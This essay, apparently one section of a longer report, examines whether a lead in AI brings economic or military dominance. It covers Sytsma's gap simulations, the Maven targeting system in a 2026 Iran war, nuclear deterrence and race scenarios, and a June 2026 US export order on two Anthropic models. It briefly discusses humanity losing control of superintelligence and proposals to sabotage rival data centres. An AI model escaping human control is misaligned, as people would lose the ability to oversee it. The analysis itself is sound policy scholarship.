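The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI technology, in deployment (how widely their economies use AI), in the hardware available to run it and in ordinary capital such as factories. It measures the gaps in natural logarithms, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. Sytsma calls the lead a decisive economic advantage when the gaps reinforce one another and widen so fast that the follower cannot restore the balance. The term describes resources and doesn't imply that the leader can force others to do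 what it wants.

Income follows from the other gaps:

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

In simplified notation, the yearly changes are:

- change in technology gap = a × technology gap + p × deployment gap
- change in deployment gap = b × deployment gap + q × technology gap − a penalty if hardware is short
- change in hardware gap = c × hardware gap + r × income gap

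The letters a, b and c describe how each gap changes on its own. If a is −0.14, knowledge leaks to the follower quickly enough to halve the technology gap in five years. If a is positive, the technology gap grows on its own because the leader uses its better AI to build still better AI, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The other letters describe how the gaps affect one another. Systems in wide use generate data and experience that improve the technology (p), better technology gets wider use (q), and a richer bloc buys more hardware (r). A temporary head start also widens the gaps at first, then fades.

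Two circumstances, the speed of investment and the supply of hardware, produce four cases:

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits the use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital adjusts quickly** | Technology and deployment alone decide whether the gaps widen | The shortage holds the leader back unless its income buys enough hardware |
| **Capital adjusts slowly** | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | Income, hardware, deployment and technology reinforce one another with delays |

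With plentiful hardware, the gaps close if a + b is negative and ab is greater than pq. The second condition compares how fast the leads fade with how strongly they reinforce each other. If a and b are both −0.2, each gap on its own would halve in about three and a half years, and ab is 0.04. The gaps then close if p and q are both 0.1, because pq is 0.01, but widen without limit if both are 0.3, because pq is 0.09. So a leader can keep extending its lead even if its technology leaks and its AI doesn't speed up its own improvement.

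When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, the condition changes, and the gaps widen if pr is greater than a(c + r). If p is still 0.3 and a is still −0.2, with c also at −0.2 and r at 0.05, then pr is 0.015 and a(c + r) is 0.03, so the shortage keeps the gaps from widening. If the leader puts twice as much of its extra income into hardware, r becomes 0.1, pr rises to 0.03, a(c + r) falls to 0.02, and the gaps widen again. The shortage therefore protects the follower only until the leader can spend enough on hardware to overcome it.

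### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random, evenly across wide ranges, and simulated 20 years for each draw. Sytsma made 500 draws for each combination of capital speed (fast or slow) and head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months). At the extreme, a two-year head start could give the leader a sevenfold advantage in one dimension before any feedback.

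| Quantity | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap left alone (a) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Studies of how research loses value; estimates of AI-automated software research |
| Deployment gap left alone (b) | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| Hardware gap left alone (c) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip plants and data centres |
| Learning from use (p) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
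| Better technology widening use (q) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Income buying hardware (r) | 0.003 to 0.1 | From current cloud spending to a wartime mobilisation |
| Productivity of AI compared with a person | 1 to 16 times | Round-the-clock work and up to fourfold efficiency |

Sytsma counted a run as extreme dominance if the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year to reach that ratio.

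| Head start | Gaps close, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Gaps close, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made dominance more extreme but hardly changed how often the gaps closed. In the remaining 28 percent of runs, the gaps were widening so slowly that after 20 years the leader's income was only about 30 percent higher on average.

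These figures depend mostly on how often a was positive, which Sytsma's choice of range largely determined, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. The range for a runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so a was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, or some 2,500. In those runs the technology gap fed itself and was bound to widen, because nothing else in Sytsma's ranges is strong enough to offset a positive a. Of these runs, 1,942, or 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, or between 5 and 6 percent. Runs with a positive a therefore made up 96 percent of those that reached a hundredfold gap.

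For a to be positive, the leader must also keep enough of the gain from AI that speeds up AI research. To get the upper limit of 0.50, Sytsma assumed that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others copy it. If nearly all of it leaked, a would be close to zero or negative, however fast AI was improving itself.

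The two groups also differed in speed. Sytsma's essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which summarises the report of the same title, gives a median of about ten years to a hundredfold gap when the technology gap is self-reinforcing, and 14.5 years when it is not. Some of the self-reinforcing runs took only three years. Nearly all of the slower cases came from leaders who reinvested their income in hardware. Only two came from the loop between use and learning alone, because a leader that expands its use of AI soon runs short of chips.

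### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma then reran the simulations that had ended in a hundredfold gap, starting from the point when the leader's income first passed five times the follower's and having the follower try one of two policies. "Full-stack denial" represents holding back both the leader's research and its hardware, for example through tight controls on advanced chips and their supply chain. "Ecosystem containment" represents keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, procurement rules and restrictions on vendors. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

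| Policy and strength | Technology gap feeds itself | Technology gap does not feed itself |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial did not prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in the self-feeding cases and 6.9 years in the slower ones. Earlier action helped, and strong denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of the self-feeding cases if the follower applied it well before the fivefold mark. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, although in the slower cases strong denial worked about equally well from several early starting points.

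The columns differ partly because of the size of the policies. Strong denial lowers a by only 0.06, while the draws for a went as high as 0.50, so most positive values stayed positive. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs.

China could only partly carry out denial, the policy that works best in the simulations. Denial resembles American export controls, except that in the model the follower imposes it on the leader. China, the follower in chips, can withhold gallium and rare earths, but it doesn't control the advanced processors, memory or lithography machines that the United States depends on.

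### If people remain necessary

Both models' conclusions depend mostly on the assumption that AI can fully replace human labour. Sytsma adds AI labour to human labour, so if AI does the work of 99 extra people for each human worker, effective labour rises a hundredfold and a shortage of people never limits production. If people instead had to do a tenth of the work on every product, even infinitely fast AI could raise output no more than tenfold, because that tenth would take as long as before. The human part would have to shrink to 1 percent to allow a hundredfold gain.

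An appendix to the RAND report relaxes the assumption that AI and people are perfect substitutes, using algebra rather than new simulations. It finds that imperfect substitution weakens the feedbacks while people still do much of the work, but that this effect disappears as AI comes to do most of it. The algebra covers only cases in which AI and people are still fairly good substitutes. If some human work were indispensable, the feedbacks would weaken further as AI spread, a runaway lead would be much harder to achieve, and the simulated percentages would no longer apply.

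Davidson's growth formula also assumes full automation, but the argument about German factories assumes a transitional period in which AI still needs human labor. Much of the diffusion Davidson expects happens during that period. The longer AI needs human labor, the weaker the case for a lasting lead, because growth is slower and more know-how spreads.

The models set different conditions for dominance. In Davidson's, dominance depends on the total size of the economy, and a small country would have to reach half of world output. Sytsma compares output per person, so population plays no part. Since China has about four times as many people as the United States, a hundredfold American lead per person would be about a 25-fold lead in total output. Sytsma's model also includes only two blocs, which do not trade with each other. It can show whether one bloc would overwhelm the other, but not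 whether Europe or India would keep up with them, which a two-power order also depends on. Davidson and Sytsma also differ on what economic dominance would lead to. Davidson presents outgrowing the world as a route to a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for "complete world domination", but sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would turn into political or military dominance.

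### The case for slower growth

A hundredfold gap within 20 years would require growth that few economists expect. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but expect it to affect GDP only after long and variable lags. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out a wider range for 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in their modest scenario, while in their extreme one it does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows 15 percent a year.

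If the United States grew 5 percent a year for 20 years and everyone else grew 2 percent, its output would rise 1.8-fold relative to theirs, and its share of the world economy would go from 25 to 37 percent. If it grew 15 percent a year instead, the relative gain would be 11-fold. That is far below Sytsma's hundredfold, but the United States would pass half of world output, Davidson's threshold, after about nine years. Both calculations assume that none of the extra growth spreads abroad, so even in the extreme scenario the size of the lead depends on diffusion.

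The best-known low estimate dates from 2024, when the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add at most 0.66 percent to total factor productivity over ten years, as 梁 (2026) recounts in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*. Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra workers and capital cannot explain, and in the US it normally rises 1 to 1.5 percent every year. Acemoglu divided jobs into tasks and multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. If AI affected 5 percent of tasks and cut their cost by 13 percent, for example, the gain would be 0.65 percent. The result depends on those two inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula in the same year and reached a very different conclusion.

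Acemoglu's numbers reflect AI as it was in 2024, and models can now do a much wider range of tasks. He is still doubtful. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) reprints posts from that autumn in which Acemoglu grants that the models are impressive but suggests that laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence.

American statistics don't yet show an acceleration. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that by mid-2026 AI had affected productivity only slightly and most firms used it lightly or not at all. This is weak evidence about the next decade. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains appeared in those statistics in the mid-1990s, as 梁 notes.

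Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, explain why the lag may be long. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider the technology transformative, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether simulated testing and reformed regulators could shorten the trials, and they don't treat such obstacles as permanent. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

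Kapoor and colleagues' work also bears on whether *a* is positive in Sytsma's model. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first open-ended tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. This result applies to the models of 2026 and may not hold for long, so they plan to repeat the tests regularly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it hard for any leader to keep the gains to itself.

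In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that general-purpose technologies shift the balance of power over decades. They favour the country that spreads them most widely through its economy, he argues, even if another country dominates the newest industry. In the late 19th century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States rose faster because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and used machine tools in many industries.

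Slow institutions hold back both leaders and followers, so they make a runaway lead within 20 years less likely, but they don't ensure that everyone ends up level. If two countries have equally good models but one adapts its hospitals, factories and regulators much faster, its lead in deployment will grow. Sytsma's essay makes the same point about China, whose ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure at scale could give it an advantage even without the best models.

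## Military power: AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the limits of an AI advantage

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gives some evidence on whether a lead in AI brings military power. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the US company Palantir. According to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Palantir's technology chief expects people to remember this as the first large-scale combat operation really driven by AI. Palantir has an interest in that view, but Pentagon officials have also given Maven much of the credit for the pace of the strikes.

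### What Maven does

Before an air strike, a military staff has to find a possible target, identify it, choose a weapon, give the order and check the result. American staffs used to move information by hand between eight or nine separate systems to complete these steps. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven puts them all on one screen, with satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence combined on a single map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models mark and label possible targets, and a person checks the labels. The software then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target by time, distance and fuel, and the user orders the strike and watches its effects. A language model, which in Iran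 was Anthropic's Claude, summarises documents and answers questions.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The exercises had no real enemy and covered only urgent targets, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would matter.

Maven's contribution to the first day in Iran is harder to measure. CSIS calls 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But the United States had compiled target lists for decades, so people had probably chosen many of those sites long before the war. The pace also fell after the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

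### The school in Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to 182, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base. Walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by about 2017, and the school had its own website, but US databases still listed the site as military. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

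Early reports blamed people for the school strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials who said that analysts had missed the changes. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have caught them by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that information on possible targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

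Later evidence suggests that the way staff used the software also contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. Maven took in the Minab record and recommended the site as a first-day target. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that checks records for such inconsistencies.

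These accounts are largely consistent. People created the false record, and commanders went ahead despite the warnings. Maven cut target-list work from hours to minutes, which left less time to notice the mistake. The Pentagon could have used some of the labour this saved to check targets, but it had cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. By late November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

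AI could in principle reduce such errors, but there is little sign yet that it has. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

### What the speed achieved

The White House said the 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. The opening strikes hit Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son has since taken over. American commanders said fast targeting stopped Iranian forces from recovering between attacks.

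Iran nevertheless kept fighting. In July, despite a nominal ceasefire, each side claimed to have hit dozens of targets within 48 hours (Yeung and Lendon, 2026, *The US is striking Iran again*). That month the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). In late August, Ben Ari (2026) found in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that Iran was still disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, that its nuclear programme remained unresolved and that the war was draining American military stocks. In early December Iran claimed that more tankers had hit mines in the strait.

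Faster targeting could not produce more missiles or more targets worth hitting, and it could not give Iran a reason to concede. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Shuker and Milburn (2026) went further in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, arguing in July that Iran was dictating the terms of peace. Iran's hold on the strait gives it the kind of leverage Hirschman described, and sea mines are an old and cheap way to use that leverage.

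The United States might have done worse without AI, and one war can't show whether it would have. A lead in AI could also matter more between opponents of similar strength, where a small advantage in speed might decide which side loses its air defences first.

### The case that AI centralises military power

Armies have always needed many people, which favours populous states and gives soldiers some power to refuse orders. If software can do the work of a large staff, and machines later replace crews and infantry, military strength will depend more on chips, factories and electricity. China has more people but the United States has far more compute, so this change would favour Washington over Beijing, and both over everyone else. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes a speaker at a Palantir event who called this "a have, have-not world" and wanted the West to have capabilities that others lacked.

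The Iran war gives only limited support to the idea that compute decides who has military AI capabilities. According to Breaking Defense, Pentagon users used 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day during the air campaign. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $200,000 a day, roughly a tenth of the price of one Tomahawk missile. Many states could afford that much AI, but far fewer have the satellites, aircraft and missiles that made it useful.

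Cyber operations probably depend more directly on compute. Skilled people are scarce, but a state can run as many copies of a skilled model as its chips allow, so more chips let it search more of an opponent's software for weaknesses and repair more of its own. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that AI could also improve defence but worry about attacks on the systems leaders use to command their forces. A government could enter a crisis without knowing that an opponent had already broken into its networks.

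AI would change the balance of military power most if it weakened nuclear deterrence. A weaker state can deter a stronger one if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to strike back. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors, data processing and accuracy were already making these weapons harder to hide. Some writers cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. A state with either capability could threaten a nuclear rival with little fear of retaliation.

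### Why nuclear forces are hard to disarm

A successful disarming strike has to destroy almost everything. Suppose a state hides 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percent. If the attacker's chance against each launcher rises to 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 100 is still only 37 percent. To have a nine-in-ten chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about 99.9 percent against each. The defender can meanwhile add decoys, move its launchers more often or build more of them, and the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation beforehand.

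This calculation assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others, and AI is most worrying where that assumption fails. A cyberattack that disabled the command network, or a new way of seeing through camouflage, could make all 100 launchers vulnerable at once. In a 2025 RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon nonetheless argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear state. He thinks even superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would struggle to overcome them.

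Even if Fearon is right, governments may not believe it, so AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever making a disarming strike possible. Rendall and colleagues warn that an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. A state whose leaders expect to have only minutes to respond might let software decide whether to launch. Several governments have pledged that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union built a partly automatic retaliation system, known as the dead hand, and a weaker state that is falling further behind might find such a system attractive.

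### Cheap drones and slow organisations

AI has often helped the weaker side in Ukraine. Small attack drones cost a few hundred dollars, and Ukraine has built them by the million. Russian jamming often cuts the link to the pilot just before the drone reaches its target. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that software that steers the drone through this last stretch raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a hit takes between one and two drones on average, down from almost seven. The models are small enough to run on cheap chips inside the drone, so American control of the largest data centres has little effect on who can use this software.

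Cheap drones can also threaten expensive forces far from the front. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones smuggled into Russia in lorries to attack bombers at several air bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and ten destroyed. Even by the American estimate, the loss was serious for Russia, whose long-range bombers are part of its nuclear forces.

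But Ukraine still depended on larger powers. Many of the motors, batteries and cameras in its drones came from China, and it relied on American intelligence to find distant targets. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing that intelligence for about a week to pressure Ukraine. Ukraine's experience therefore supports the claim that AI spreads military capability, but it also shows that a state can gain capability and still be vulnerable to pressure from other states.

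Large systems such as Maven spread more slowly than drones because they require much more from the organisations that use them. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that how quickly armed forces adopt an innovation depends on its cost and how much they must reorganise to use it. Maven needs accurate databases, staff who know what the software does not check, and commanders who leave time for review. The United States struggled with all of these in Minab. Government auditors found in 2025 that the wider US plan to link every service's sensors and commanders also lacked a guiding framework. Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviewing the people involved in the Minab strike, although commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. A rival with slightly worse models could make up much of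 the difference by correcting its mistakes faster.

### When a trailing power might attack first

These limits apply to today's AI. If a future lead in AI would let a state defeat any opponent, a trailing state would have a reason to attack before the leader got that far. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts how the United States, China and less powerful states would act in that situation without an agreement to prevent dangerous AI development. In its forecast, both superpowers join a race to superintelligence with heavy state backing, and the race ends in one of three ways.

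| Ending | How it comes about |
|---|---|
| One state dominates | The leader builds superintelligence, keeps control of it and gains a decisive advantage over everyone else |
| A trailing power attacks first | It sees that it will lose everything if it waits, and tries to disable the leader's research by force |
| Control of AI is lost | A state builds superintelligence but cannot control it, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power |

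In the model, two superpowers compete for a time, but the race ends with one or neither of them in charge, or with a highly destructive war. None of these endings is a lasting two-power order. Middle powers cannot compete or stop the race alone. They can ally with a superpower and hope it wins, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager", but they would then have no protection against that superpower.

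The endings follow from the strong assumptions that access to AI decides almost everything else and that, once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI also improves fastest. The leader's advantage can then only grow. This is a stronger version of the self-reinforcing technology gap in Sytsma's simulations, because here the follower can't copy enough to keep up. For the attack to happen, the trailing state must also be able to see or predict the leader's progress. If progress levels off before AI can automate research, many other factors matter, and the model gives no comparable prediction.

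A rough calculation shows how much the attack ending needs. Let *p* be the chance that the leader will come to dominate if nobody stops it, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, *L* the loss from being dominated and *W* the cost of the war. Attacking makes sense only if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *W*.

If *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.4, an attack makes sense only if the war would be less than a fifth as bad as domination. If *p* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.8, the war could be up to 72 percent as bad. Attack is therefore much more tempting to leaders who are nearly certain both that they are losing and that force would work.

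Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that leaders will be so certain. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so judge *p* to be small. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, so *s* may be small too. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, *W* could be enormous. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself could change a government's estimates within weeks. Taiwan's role in chipmaking adds to the danger, because China already claims the island.

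Rendall and colleagues name three risks in their title: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. These closely resemble the three endings, but the group doesn't think the race is inevitable, or even that it has clearly begun. China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

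Others reach a similar conclusion from the assumption that superintelligence would be decisive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the assumption used to justify a race also makes the race self-defeating. The more decisive superintelligence would be, the more reason a rival has to attack, and the more dangerous it would be for its makers to lose control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest once the harm from losing control exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. That seems right if both sides stop. A state that stops alone gives up the benefit while its rival may still lose control of superintelligence, so each would need good evidence that the other had stopped.

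### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals could restrain each other without such an agreement. It proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a name that recalls the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by spying and covertly interfering with training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centres' power or cooling, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Since every state would expect this, none would make the attempt. The paper argues that states already deter each other this way, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. To limit escalation, it recommends building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance which acts would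 bring which response.

One important weakness in comparing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to nuclear deterrence is that a state relying on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, while a state with secure nuclear weapons can wait and still retaliate after an attack. MAIM could therefore encourage early attacks in the crises it is meant to calm. In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned whether such a system would be stable.

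In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the sabotage would work, because a government may not see how close its rival is, nobody has defined which step would justify an attack, and work can move from a damaged data centre to others. The last point is especially strong because the US has so much spare compute that China would have to disable many sites at once. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of AI catastrophe, is more sympathetic to the idea but thinks it needs clearer and earlier red lines.

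Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that deterrence has never required certainty. Soviet and American leaders didn't know exactly what would make the other side fire, and that doubt made them careful. This is a reasonable defence of hidden sabotage, which might delay a project without starting a war. It is a much weaker defence of bombing a nuclear power's data centres, because misjudging the response could do more harm than losing the race.

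### Whether two-power systems are stable

Scholars argued during the Cold War over how dangerous two-power systems are. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), held that they are safer than systems with several great powers. He argued that each side knows its main opponent and watches it closely, and can respond to a threat by building up its own strength instead of relying on allies who may hesitate or pull it into their own quarrels. John Mearsheimer agrees in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), partly because two powers form only one pair that could fight, while five form ten. He adds that power in a two-power system is more likely to be evenly divided and is easier to judge. The Cold War is only partial evidence for this view, since nuclear weapons may have kept the peace regardless of the number of powers.

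Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that a militarily strong state that expects a deep and lasting decline may prefer to fight while it still can. If there are several great powers, it needs a large military advantage before it will attack, because the others might join against it or gain from its exhaustion. In a two-power system, it has only one opponent to defeat, so it may attack even when the two are roughly equal. Copeland's examples include Sparta's war with Athens and Carthage's with Rome.

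AI could remove several of the conditions that Waltz and Mearsheimer relied on. Each side could badly misjudge the other, because satellites that can count missile silos can't measure how good an unreleased model is. A state can also build up its own strength only if it has time. Being a few months behind in AI matters little while progress is gradual, but if AI greatly speeds up its own development, the same gap could look permanent, which would be the steep decline Copeland fears. However, a declining state with secure nuclear forces has much less to fear from falling behind, because it can still retaliate.

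Copeland's theory imperfectly fits the attack modeled in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. His attacker is usually a leading military power that expects to decline, while the paper's attacker is already behind. China would be an unusual attacker in Copeland's theory because its military budget is much smaller than that of the United States. The United States could fit the theory better if it came to believe that China was about to overtake it in AI.

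Waltz also expected the two leading powers to depend little on their allies. But the United States relies on Taiwanese and Dutch chip suppliers, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the processors that the American lead depends on.

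## The US order of June 2026 that cut foreign access to two AI models

For 18 days in June 2026, the United States barred foreigners from using the two most capable models of the American company Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls (rules that require government permission to provide technology to foreigners) against a particular frontier model. The order is the most direct evidence so far on whether Washington's authority over AI companies gives it a chokepoint over other countries, and on the drawbacks of using one.

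### From release to recall

In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It kept the model from the public because attackers could use the same skill. The organisations, partners in Project Glasswing, searched their own code and had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. On 2 June the company invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of these organisations run or supply power, water, health care and communications. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the new countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's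 cybersecurity agency was also about to join.

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a voluntary review, in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public, with smaller AI systems monitoring each conversation and blocking dangerous requests. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Within hours Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

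Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An ordinary account shows an email address, a payment card and a rough location, none of which proves citizenship. Filtering by location would have let in foreigners living in the US and blocked Americans abroad. Many people also use a model through another company's software, so the developer sees that company's account and has no information about the user.

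On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 organisations regained access to the model, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick ended the requirement for both models, and access returned from 1 July.

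### Whether using a model is an export

The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The department can send one without the public consultation that normally precedes a general rule. Officials had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

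Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision fits the order badly because the licence requirement also covered every user in Canada and Japan.

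Export law also applies inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian researcher on a US work visa opens a controlled file, for example, that counts as an export to India. The rule doesn't treat US citizens and lawful permanent residents as foreigners. It is a fairly good fit for Anthropic employees who handle the model's parameters, since the parameters are the technology itself. Rozenshtein points out that the rule could also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

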